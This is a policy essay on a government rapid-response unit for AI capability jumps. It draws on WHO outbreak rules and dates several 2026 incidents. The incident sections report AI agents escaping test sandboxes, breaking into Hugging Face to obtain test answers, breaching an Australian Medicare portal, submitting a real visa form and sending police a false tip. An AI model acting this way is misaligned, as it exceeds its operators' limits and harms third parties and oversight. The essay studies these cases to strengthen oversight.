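# Designing a Government Rapid Response to Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

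## What a capability jump is and what a response unit is for

A rapid response unit for artificial intelligence is a standing government team that receives early reports of dangerous gains in what AI systems can do, checks them, and starts the official response within hours or days. It most closely resembles the outbreak alarm of the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which states report disease events to the World Health Organization. Researchers outlined a US version for AI in 2024. The announcement of a single model in April 2026 made their proposal a practical question for several agencies at once.

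The unit deals with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is larger or earlier than governments and defenders had prepared for. The same model may therefore be an emergency for a ministry with no plan and close to routine for one that has rehearsed. Steady progress also produces a jump when it passes a level of capability that nobody was watching for.

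Suppose an engineer at an AI company calls a government hotline to report that a model still in training has taken over a test network, which no earlier model had managed. The call is a signal, meaning any unchecked report, test result or rumour of a jump or an incident. Verification means checking whether the claim is true and how serious it is. Here, government testers might rerun the attack on their own network. A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires a named official to take a specific step. For example, if the testers succeed twice, the unit's director must phone the national security adviser within two hours. A declaration is the formal decision that an emergency exists, and it activates powers, funding or duties reserved for emergencies.

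### Jumps and incidents

A jump means that a system can newly do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it that way. An incident means that harm or a breach has already occurred. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was a jump. The clearest incident of that summer came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes what happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment with no internet access. The models broke out and moved through the company's internal network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that the answers to their test were stored at Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets, and, without being told to, broke into its systems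 using stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws. On the available evidence, OpenAI found out about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion.

A unit has to handle both incidents and jumps, because each is often the first evidence of the other. The July break-in revealed what an unreleased model could do, and a jump like April's makes later incidents more likely. After an incident, the unit has to contain damage and preserve evidence. A jump may instead give it a few weeks to prepare, but with no victim to point to, the unit will find it much harder to persuade a busy minister to act.

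### How a jump arrives

The familiar source of a capability jump is a new training run. A developer finishes a model and is the first to learn that it can do something its predecessor could not.

A jump can also occur in a model already on the market through better elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do with prompts, tools, further training or longer runs. Both outsiders and the developer can do this. When someone finds a better method, everyone who has it can do more with the model, and the developer may learn of it late.

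Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder still because nobody can recall them. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that when a government vets a closed model, it is partly vetting the model's safeguards. Attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model, so the bar for approving its release may be prohibitively high.

A unit that relied only on developers' reports would miss much of what it exists to detect. Only a domestic training run reliably begins with someone the government can contact. A foreign company may have no duty to report to the unit's government, and the first sign of its progress may be a public release. Theft puts an existing capability in new hands, and the thief has every reason to hide it.

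### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the model, unaided, combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

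Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix flaws before comparable tools spread. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and then combine those exploits into complete attacks.

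Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the announcement, describes a larger jump than most earlier releases brought. It also records that staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review that the company had never before thought necessary. A footnote adds that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written safety rules, so the decision was discretionary.

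Washington was badly placed for this because on 20 March the White House had published a legislative framework meant to leave AI companies largely free, as GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) recounts. According to a company official in Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, however, Anthropic had briefed senior people across the government before the announcement, including staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect power plants and banks, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

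On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) notes that many of them happened to be in town already for an industry gathering. By that Friday, the Bank of Canada had met with Canada's major lenders, and White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out".

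Access to the model was uneven across the government. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access to it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), while CAISI was reportedly testing it. The National Security Agency was using it even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA had by then lost more than a third of its workforce. Dean Ball, who had co-written the administration's AI Action Plan, told The Hill that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". Financial regulators, who already had a relationship with the people they needed to warn, responded fastest. Nobody reported an equivalent meeting that week for the power grid or the water supply.

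### How large the jump was

In April, officials had to rely mainly on the developer's own account of how large the gain was. The most careful public estimate came two months later, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

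Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which means building a working attack on a known flaw. Epoch AI was much less sure about a jump in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the count of serious recorded vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. This rise does not prove a leap in capability, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on looking as the $100 million in credits allowed. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, got one minor vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the practical advantage in discovery probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

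Some of the public argument came from people testing different things. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that partners received in April was far stronger. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare them were too easy to show the difference. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, had the same difficulty. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a "step up" in a field that was already improving fast. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later the institute tested a newer version, which in 3 of 10 attempts completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

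So a first measurement can be too low, and a good one can take two months and still leave an interval from three months to more than a year. A response unit will have to make decisions with less evidence than that.

### Where the proposal came from

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats that leave little time to act. It works through three plausible scenarios, looking at what officials would notice, what they could do and where the gaps lie. In the first, a company lets a model automate its research, progress accelerates tenfold, and the system escapes control. Some of the company's employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call, a detail that now looks shrewd. The other two scenarios involve a foreign actor who steals a model's parameters, and users who bypass a public model's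 safeguards to develop biological weapons.

The paper recommended an AI Emergency Response Unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. It also called for a hotline staffed by people able to recognise an AI emergency, auditors inside the companies, written conditions for activating response plans, and regular drills. The researchers had no emergency to study, so they relied on plausible scenarios. Mythos then matched none of these closely, because the developer noticed the danger, kept control of the model and told the government.

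In 2025 the proposals began to include budgets and reporting lines. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed expanding CAISI, which then had a budget of $10 million a year, into a body costing $67–155 million a year. Its director would be able to warn the President directly and convene emergency sessions of National Security Council committees. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* called for joint exercises with industry and contingency plans that would allow a quick policy response.

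After April 2026, the emphasis moved to information. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed a federal hub for AI risk information under the Director of National Intelligence. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, called for an AI threat fusion center and described government and industry as playing a "pickup game", making up the rules as they went. She wrote after the government forced two Anthropic models offline in June. The same episode led Rasser (2026) to call for intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

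### Whether a unit is needed at all

Opponents of a response unit can make a reasonable case from the April events. The developer found the danger, briefed officials, withheld the model and equipped defenders. Treasury and the Federal Reserve met with the bank chiefs the same day. CAISI was already running tests. GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, went on sale and no cyber catastrophe followed. On this view, the government needs only a better contact list and perhaps more staff at CAISI, whose voluntary reviews Ball and his co-author Kevin Frazier regard as the right place to start.

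Some critics go further and dismiss most such risks as hypotheticals. They include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, though Sacks conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". Others fear how officials will use the power to intervene. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the June action a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI and in central control over computing in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A response unit may well find too many emergencies, because its job is to look for them.

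April is a weak precedent because it was an easy case. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that a few weeks' head start may have been enough for software defenders, but vaccines and protective stockpiles take far longer, and an open-weight model cannot be recalled once released. Voluntary cooperation also depends on goodwill, and Anthropic was suing the government while briefing it. Executives who expect a crackdown may hesitate to call. In July, OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done, so it had nothing to volunteer, regardless of goodwill.

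Overreach is a serious concern, but it is not a reason to keep the current arrangements, since the bluntest intervention of the year came from a government without settled procedures. A team that could test a claim and offer something milder than a shutdown might have reduced the pressure for one, though nobody can show that it would have. The record supports a fairly strong case for a unit that gathers information and checks claims, but a weaker one for giving it sweeping powers of its own. The unit does not have to be a new agency. CAISI has the testers and the White House now has an AI task force, so what is missing may be mostly overnight staffing and a written plan.

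### The order of work

No statute prescribes how such a unit should proceed. As an illustration, its work falls into five tasks:

1. *Learn.* Receive signals at any hour, from developers and their employees, from foreign partners, and from the unit's own searching, since several kinds of jump come with no willing informant.
2. *Check.* Establish whether the signal is true, which version of the model it concerns, and how much worse things could be with better elicitation.
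3. *Decide.* Compare the finding with triggers written beforehand, and put the question of a declaration to the official who has the authority to make one.
4. *Act.* Warn the defenders who can use the time, get them access to the model if that helps, and restrict the model only where the law allows it and a lesser step would fail.
5. *Stand down.* End each measure when a stated condition holds. The two Anthropic models came back after 18 days, once the company and the government had reached an agreement. A unit should write down at the outset what evidence would lift a restriction, so that its end does not depend on how well the two sides are getting on.

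## How the international outbreak alarm works

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are meant to turn a doctor's suspicion in one district into a warning to every government, mainly by setting deadlines. They bind 196 states, including all 194 members of the World Health Organization (WHO), according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

The rules used to cover only a short list of diseases. The 1969 version had six, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The rules did not require governments to report anything else. WHO's members called for a broader text in 1995 and were still working on it when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread around the world from southern China in 2003. SARS was new, so it was not on the list. The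 2005 revision covers any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its origin. Anyone drafting rules for AI faces the same choice between a list and a broad definition, since a list of dangerous capabilities can include only those that somebody has already thought of.

### From the clinic to WHO

Each state must have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office sends urgent messages to WHO and collects information from hospitals, ports and other ministries. States must confirm its contact details every year. The alarmed employees in the 2024 escape scenario needed a contact like this.

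Under Annex 1 of the IHR, local health workers watch for illness or death above the level expected for the time and place, and report it upwards at once. National authorities must assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event is notifiable, Article 6 gives them another 24 hours to tell WHO. A government can therefore meet both deadlines and still take three days to pass on a report that has already reached the capital. The rules set no limit in hours for the earlier stage, between the first patient falling ill and the report reaching the capital.

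Countries decide whether they must notify WHO of an event using Annex 2, a one-page flowchart printed in full in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). They must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. They must always apply the flowchart's four questions to outbreaks of certain other diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, and to any other event of possible international concern, even one of unknown cause. The 2024 amendments added clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause as an explicit example of such an event, presumably because of Covid-19.

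Officials must ask whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. Eleven sub-questions help officials answer the main questions, and a yes to any sub-question is enough for a yes to the main question it falls under.

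### An invented outbreak

Suppose a hospital in a port city admits nine adults with severe pneumonia in one week, instead of the usual two. Three die, and two of the nine are nurses. The local laboratory rules out influenza and the known coronaviruses but can do no more. One patient attended a trade fair abroad twelve days before falling ill, and a foreign reporter has already phoned the health ministry.

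| Question | Facts that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the health impact serious? | More cases and deaths than usual, sick health workers, a laboratory that needs outside help | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody can identify the cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A patient went to an international gathering within the past month | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Foreign media are asking for information | Yes |

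The first two rows are enough to require the ministry to notify WHO, even if it doesn't know what the germ is, how it passes between people or whether the outbreak will die out. The reporter's phone call counts because one of the sub-questions covers such inquiries, and foreign attention is a fair predictor of foreign restrictions. If the hospital's report reached the ministry at nine on Monday morning, officials have until nine on Wednesday to assess it and until nine on Thursday, at the latest, to notify WHO.

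Suppose instead that the laboratory finds ordinary seasonal influenza, that all nine patients live in one care home, and that nobody has travelled or phoned. Deaths among frail residents may still make the impact serious, but that is only one yes, so the state does not have to notify WHO. It must reassess the event when it learns more. Article 8 also asks governments that lack the information to complete the flowchart to consult WHO anyway.

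The answers depend heavily on how a government interprets words like "serious", "unusual" and "significant", and the examples in Annex 2 are only guidance. The government answering the questions also stands to lose if the answer is yes.

### When a government stays silent

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources, which in practice include newspapers, doctors and rumours. Public health officials call monitoring these sources event-based surveillance. States are also supposed to tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about risks abroad that they discover through imported cases or contaminated goods, so a neighbour may report an outbreak before the affected country does.

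Before acting on a report, WHO must ask the government concerned for verification, which in the IHR means the state's own confirmation of what is happening on its territory. The government owes WHO a first reply within 24 hours, along with whatever information it has. WHO must offer to help assess the risk, and may offer outside experts, but the government can decline. WHO's only remaining option is then to share what it knows with other states, which it should do if the danger is large enough, taking the reluctant government's views into account. The weakness of this process is that WHO depends on the government under suspicion to verify the report.

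A government that reports an event gets some confidentiality in return. Under Article 11, WHO uses the information to assess the event and offer help. It generally keeps the information from other states until, for example, an emergency is declared, international spread is confirmed, or evidence shows that control measures will probably fail.

### The declaration and what it opens

The formal alarm is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), defined as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. Only WHO's Director-General can declare one, and Directors-General have done so for Ebola, Covid-19 and mpox.

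The Director-General first consults the affected state. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the process goes ahead. The Director-General picks an Emergency Committee of outside experts from a standing roster to advise on whether the event is an emergency and what WHO should recommend. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case but may not ask for a postponement. The Director-General makes the final decision and can depart from the committee's advice.

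A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers or tracing contacts, but no state has to follow them. When drafting them, the Director-General must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect health equally well. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time, and none may last beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. The expiry rule is probably the part most worth copying, because someone has to justify each extension.

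States may go further than WHO advises. If they turn away travellers or goods, or delay them for more than 24 hours, they must send WHO their reasons within 48 hours of introducing the measure.

States face no fines for breaking these rules. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or through the Director-General, and arbitration binds only those that have agreed to it. According to *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.*, by the US health policy research group KFF, the only report states must file on their own preparedness is a yearly self-assessment. Outside evaluation is voluntary. The system depends largely on states' concern for their reputations and on the chance that someone else will disclose what a state fails to report.

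### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted a set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The best known creates a level above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". To reach it, a PHEIC must come from a communicable disease and meet four conditions together:

- The disease is spreading widely in several states.
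- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It needs fast international action involving whole governments and societies.

For the conditions on spread, health systems and disruption, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full. Governments added a level above the PHEIC, the main alarm. They rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need WHO's advice.

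Another amendment requires each state to name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules, because the focal point's job was only to communicate. A new committee of states will oversee implementation, but the text describes it as consultative and non-punitive. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger compliance mechanism.

Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have acted for political reasons, mostly concerning sovereignty. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the American decision was based on "inaccuracies"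 and that the United States had helped negotiate the text, as Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies* reports.

By WHO's count, the amended rules applied to 182 of the 196 parties. The other 14 were the eleven above plus Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had an extra year because they had rejected an earlier amendment shortening the deadlines. It is unclear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a state that has refused to recognise the category. This is awkward for AI because the United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, is one of those states.

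The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but it is not yet in force. It has no alarm of its own and relies on declarations under the IHR. States cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogens. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences and receive access to the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them.

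Governments have evidently found it harder to agree on sharing dangerous pathogens than on sharing news of outbreaks. Negotiators now aim to put the annex before the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a state must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the treaty's architects cautioned against delay that month. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, has since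 joined the leadership of the talks. By mid-November Brazil's ambassador saw considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

### What carries over to AI

In a national AI alarm, developers would have roughly the role that states have under the International Health Regulations, and the response unit would have WHO's. The unit would have a large advantage over WHO because its government can pass laws with penalties. WHO has no sanctions because sovereign states would not accept them, but the designer of a national alarm has no reason to leave them out. The unit would be weaker than WHO when dealing with foreign developers, since no treaty entitles it to a reply.

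Outbreak alarms have to stay ready through long quiet periods. Eleven international outbreaks tested the IHR between 2009 and 2024, fewer than one a year. An AI unit would also need night staff for rare events, so its budget would be easy to cut. Such events may become more frequent, though, as the Mythos announcement and the break-in at Hugging Face were about three months apart.

The early uncertainty is also similar, and the IHR are most useful here. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) treat the IHR's list of diseases that states must always report as a precedent for AI. Under their framework, three kinds of event would go to international coordinators at once, before anyone knows of harm: a model's assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of its parameters, and a developer's loss of control over it. They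 argue that this rule is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer may notice that a user got help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next.

Gomez and colleagues then applied the framework to ten incidents. It worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause, but struggled with harms that build up slowly across many users. That is tolerable for a response unit, which mostly handles sudden cases. A harder problem is that nobody has a test for a dangerous jump in AI capability equivalent to the laboratory test that confirms smallpox. Epoch AI's estimate of the Mythos jump took two months and was still a wide range. An always-notify list for AI would need entries that an engineer can recognise at the time.

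Reporting can also harm those who do it. A country may lose tourists and exports, and a developer may face lawsuits, restrictions and nervous customers. The IHR limit this harm through confidentiality and a preference for mild measures. Similarly, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. WHO's right to use unofficial sources probably matters more than either of these protections, because anyone who expects the news to get out gains little by staying silent.

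### Where the comparison breaks down

Event-based surveillance has much less evidence to draw on for AI than for disease. Outbreaks usually become visible when patients turn up at clinics, where the doctors who see them have no stake in the virus. A new capability usually appears inside the company that built the model and hopes to sell it, and outsiders can notice very little until there is a release, a leak or an incident. The unit will therefore have to rely more heavily on developers' duties to report and on employees who are willing to call.

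The facts may also be secret. A developer will want to protect its methods, and a security agency may want to use the capability itself, as the National Security Agency did with Mythos Preview. Disease reporting has a milder version of this problem. When the United States accepted the IHR, it stated that it would not consider it practicable to report a health risk found abroad if doing so would undermine its armed forces. Iran objected that this put national interests above the treaty. With AI, the details can also be dangerous, since a working method for finding software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Confidentiality under the IHR ends once an emergency is under way, but an AI unit might have to warn everyone of the danger while telling only a few people how the capability works.

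Speed is the most obvious difference. As *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out, models spread cheaply once someone releases their parameters. Three days between a report and a notification may be bearable for a virus, which takes time to incubate and travel, but people could copy a leaked model onto thousands of machines in that time. Before the leak, however, the model sits in a few data centres and its developer can switch it off, which no health ministry can do to a virus. The hours before release therefore matter far more than they would in an outbreak, and the hours after it may matter much less.

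*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (March 2026) also objects that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a disease outbreak, and that AI governance has not had decades to build trust between institutions. The paper argued that governments would have to build the capacity to coordinate before the kind of shock that usually prompts reform, and such shocks came within months. The history of the IHR is only partly reassuring, since the revision that states requested in 1995 took ten years and the SARS outbreak to complete.

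The most important difference is that a dangerous AI capability can also be useful, whereas a disease is only harmful. The IHR weigh disease control against the value of travel and trade, and don't have to account for any value in the disease itself. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software also helped defenders repair it. In an AI emergency, the right response may be to keep a model away from most people while getting it to hospitals, banks and power companies as fast as possible. If officials only contained the model, they would also keep defenders from using it.

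## How late governments learn, and what the delay costs

A government can give defenders early access to a dangerous but useful model only if it learns about the model early, and in 2026 governments mostly learned late. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, about three months passed before the prime minister's office found out. This interval is the signal delay, the time from when a capability appears or an incident occurs until someone able to act learns of it. The government then needs more time to check the claim and decide what to do.

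### The stages of delay

The total delay is the time it takes the developer to notice a jump in capability, someone to tell the government, officials to verify the claim, and someone to act. A remedy for one of these delays may not shorten the others. For example, a hotline doesn't help until the developer has noticed the jump.

Noticing a jump in capability is slow because a developer sees only the results of its own tests. A test can establish a minimum level of capability, but it can't rule out that a better method would get more from the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed such methods, including better prompts and access to tools. Most raised benchmark scores by at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Where a method involved further training, that training typically cost less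 than 1% of the original run. If someone finds such a method only after release, the delay began on the day the developer finished the model.

Incidents go unnoticed for a duller reason, which is volume. Agents in training and testing produce far more activity than any staff can read.

A company that notices something usually wants to finish its own investigation before telling anyone. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI later conceded it should have given Australia its preliminary findings sooner. A frank early report also records what engineers knew and when, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that such a record could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Legal deadlines can shorten the time between discovery and reporting, but a deadline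 that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the time before discovery.

Officials then have to confirm a result they did not expect. A capability jump, unlike a break-in, has no victim that can check its own servers, and outsiders needed two months to estimate how far ahead of the trend Claude Mythos Preview was. Investigators' tools can also cause delays. When Hugging Face, the repository that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A response unit should have a similar model installed and tested beforehand.

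A government can't act until a senior official decides to, and the news has to reach that official through several people who each want to be sure before passing it on. Outbreak alarms are delayed in the same way. In 2014, WHO declared the Ebola emergency more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak.

### Five incidents in 2026

The table gives the dates for five episodes in which a model under test or in internal use acted on outside systems. Most fit the definition of a control incident, an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set.

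| Incident | Occurred | Developer noticed | Those affected heard | Public heard | Days from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | 83 |
| Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | Unclear | By 19 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic model and US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | At least 130 for May, 38–68 for August |
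| Anthropic model and Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 |

The Australian case is the best documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, turned to the Medicare portal, broke in and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it wrote to the inbox for public tip-offs at Services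 Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

Staff checked that inbox once a day and reached the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. The government had made the incident public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

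The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine within the government. Those nine days are the smallest share, but a government can fix that delay without a new law or anyone else's consent. An office that answers at any hour, like the national focal points under the International Health Regulations, would have removed most of it.

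The Hugging Face break-in looks much faster in the table, but OpenAI's technical report lists earlier signals that its staff did not escalate:

- On 26 May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline, and cyber testing resumed two days later.

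The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why the communication between agents mattered. On 8 July the agents were on the open internet again, and from 11 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the time from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation at roughly ten days, though OpenAI's dates make it nine. According to people familiar with the investigation, quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the FBI had been alerted before OpenAI noticed anything. The US government therefore learned of a serious AI incident from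 the victim before the developer knew about it.

Irregular, an outside cybersecurity contractor, was testing Google's Gemini models in May when an apparent configuration error gave the models access to the open web, and they entered three companies' systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). In late July, Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had all breached outside systems during its tests. The four companies then disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, with Google last, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Fischer and Presta add that Google disclosed only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If Irregular had called a response unit in July, that one call would have covered all four companies' breaches.

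Anthropic's two cases became public together in October. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form found the real one and submitted it. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). On 18 July, another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*). Anthropic discovered this in late September, according to Hoefer, and notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police complained about the delay.

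Several of these discoveries came from searching old records, so the dates partly reflect when companies decided to look. Prompted by OpenAI's incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three earlier break-ins, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*. The office of US Representative Casar later wrote to the company to ask who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. If Hugging Face had not caught an intruder in July, some of the other cases might still be unknown.

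The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, and the State Department processed none of the visa applications. But the delays left Services Australia unaware for 83 days that an AI agent had found and used a hole in its server. The delays also wasted warnings. Had OpenAI spotted the Medicare break-in within a week, it would have known by 26 June that its agents would break into outside systems to finish a task, fifteen days before they broke into Hugging Face.

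### The outbreak target

Public health has a simple standard for delays like these, which Frieden and colleagues (2021) proposed in *7-1-7*. A country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day of detecting it, and complete early response actions within seven days after that. Those actions include starting an investigation, getting laboratory confirmation and appointing someone to coordinate. The target is useful because it times each stage separately, so a ministry that misses it can see which stage took too long.

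Bochner and colleagues (2023) tried it on real events in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries*. They looked back at 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda:

| Target | Events that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 22 of 41 | 54% |
| Notify within 1 day | 29 of 41 | 71% |
| Complete early response within 7 days | 20 of 41 | 49% |
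| All three | 11 of 41 | 27% |

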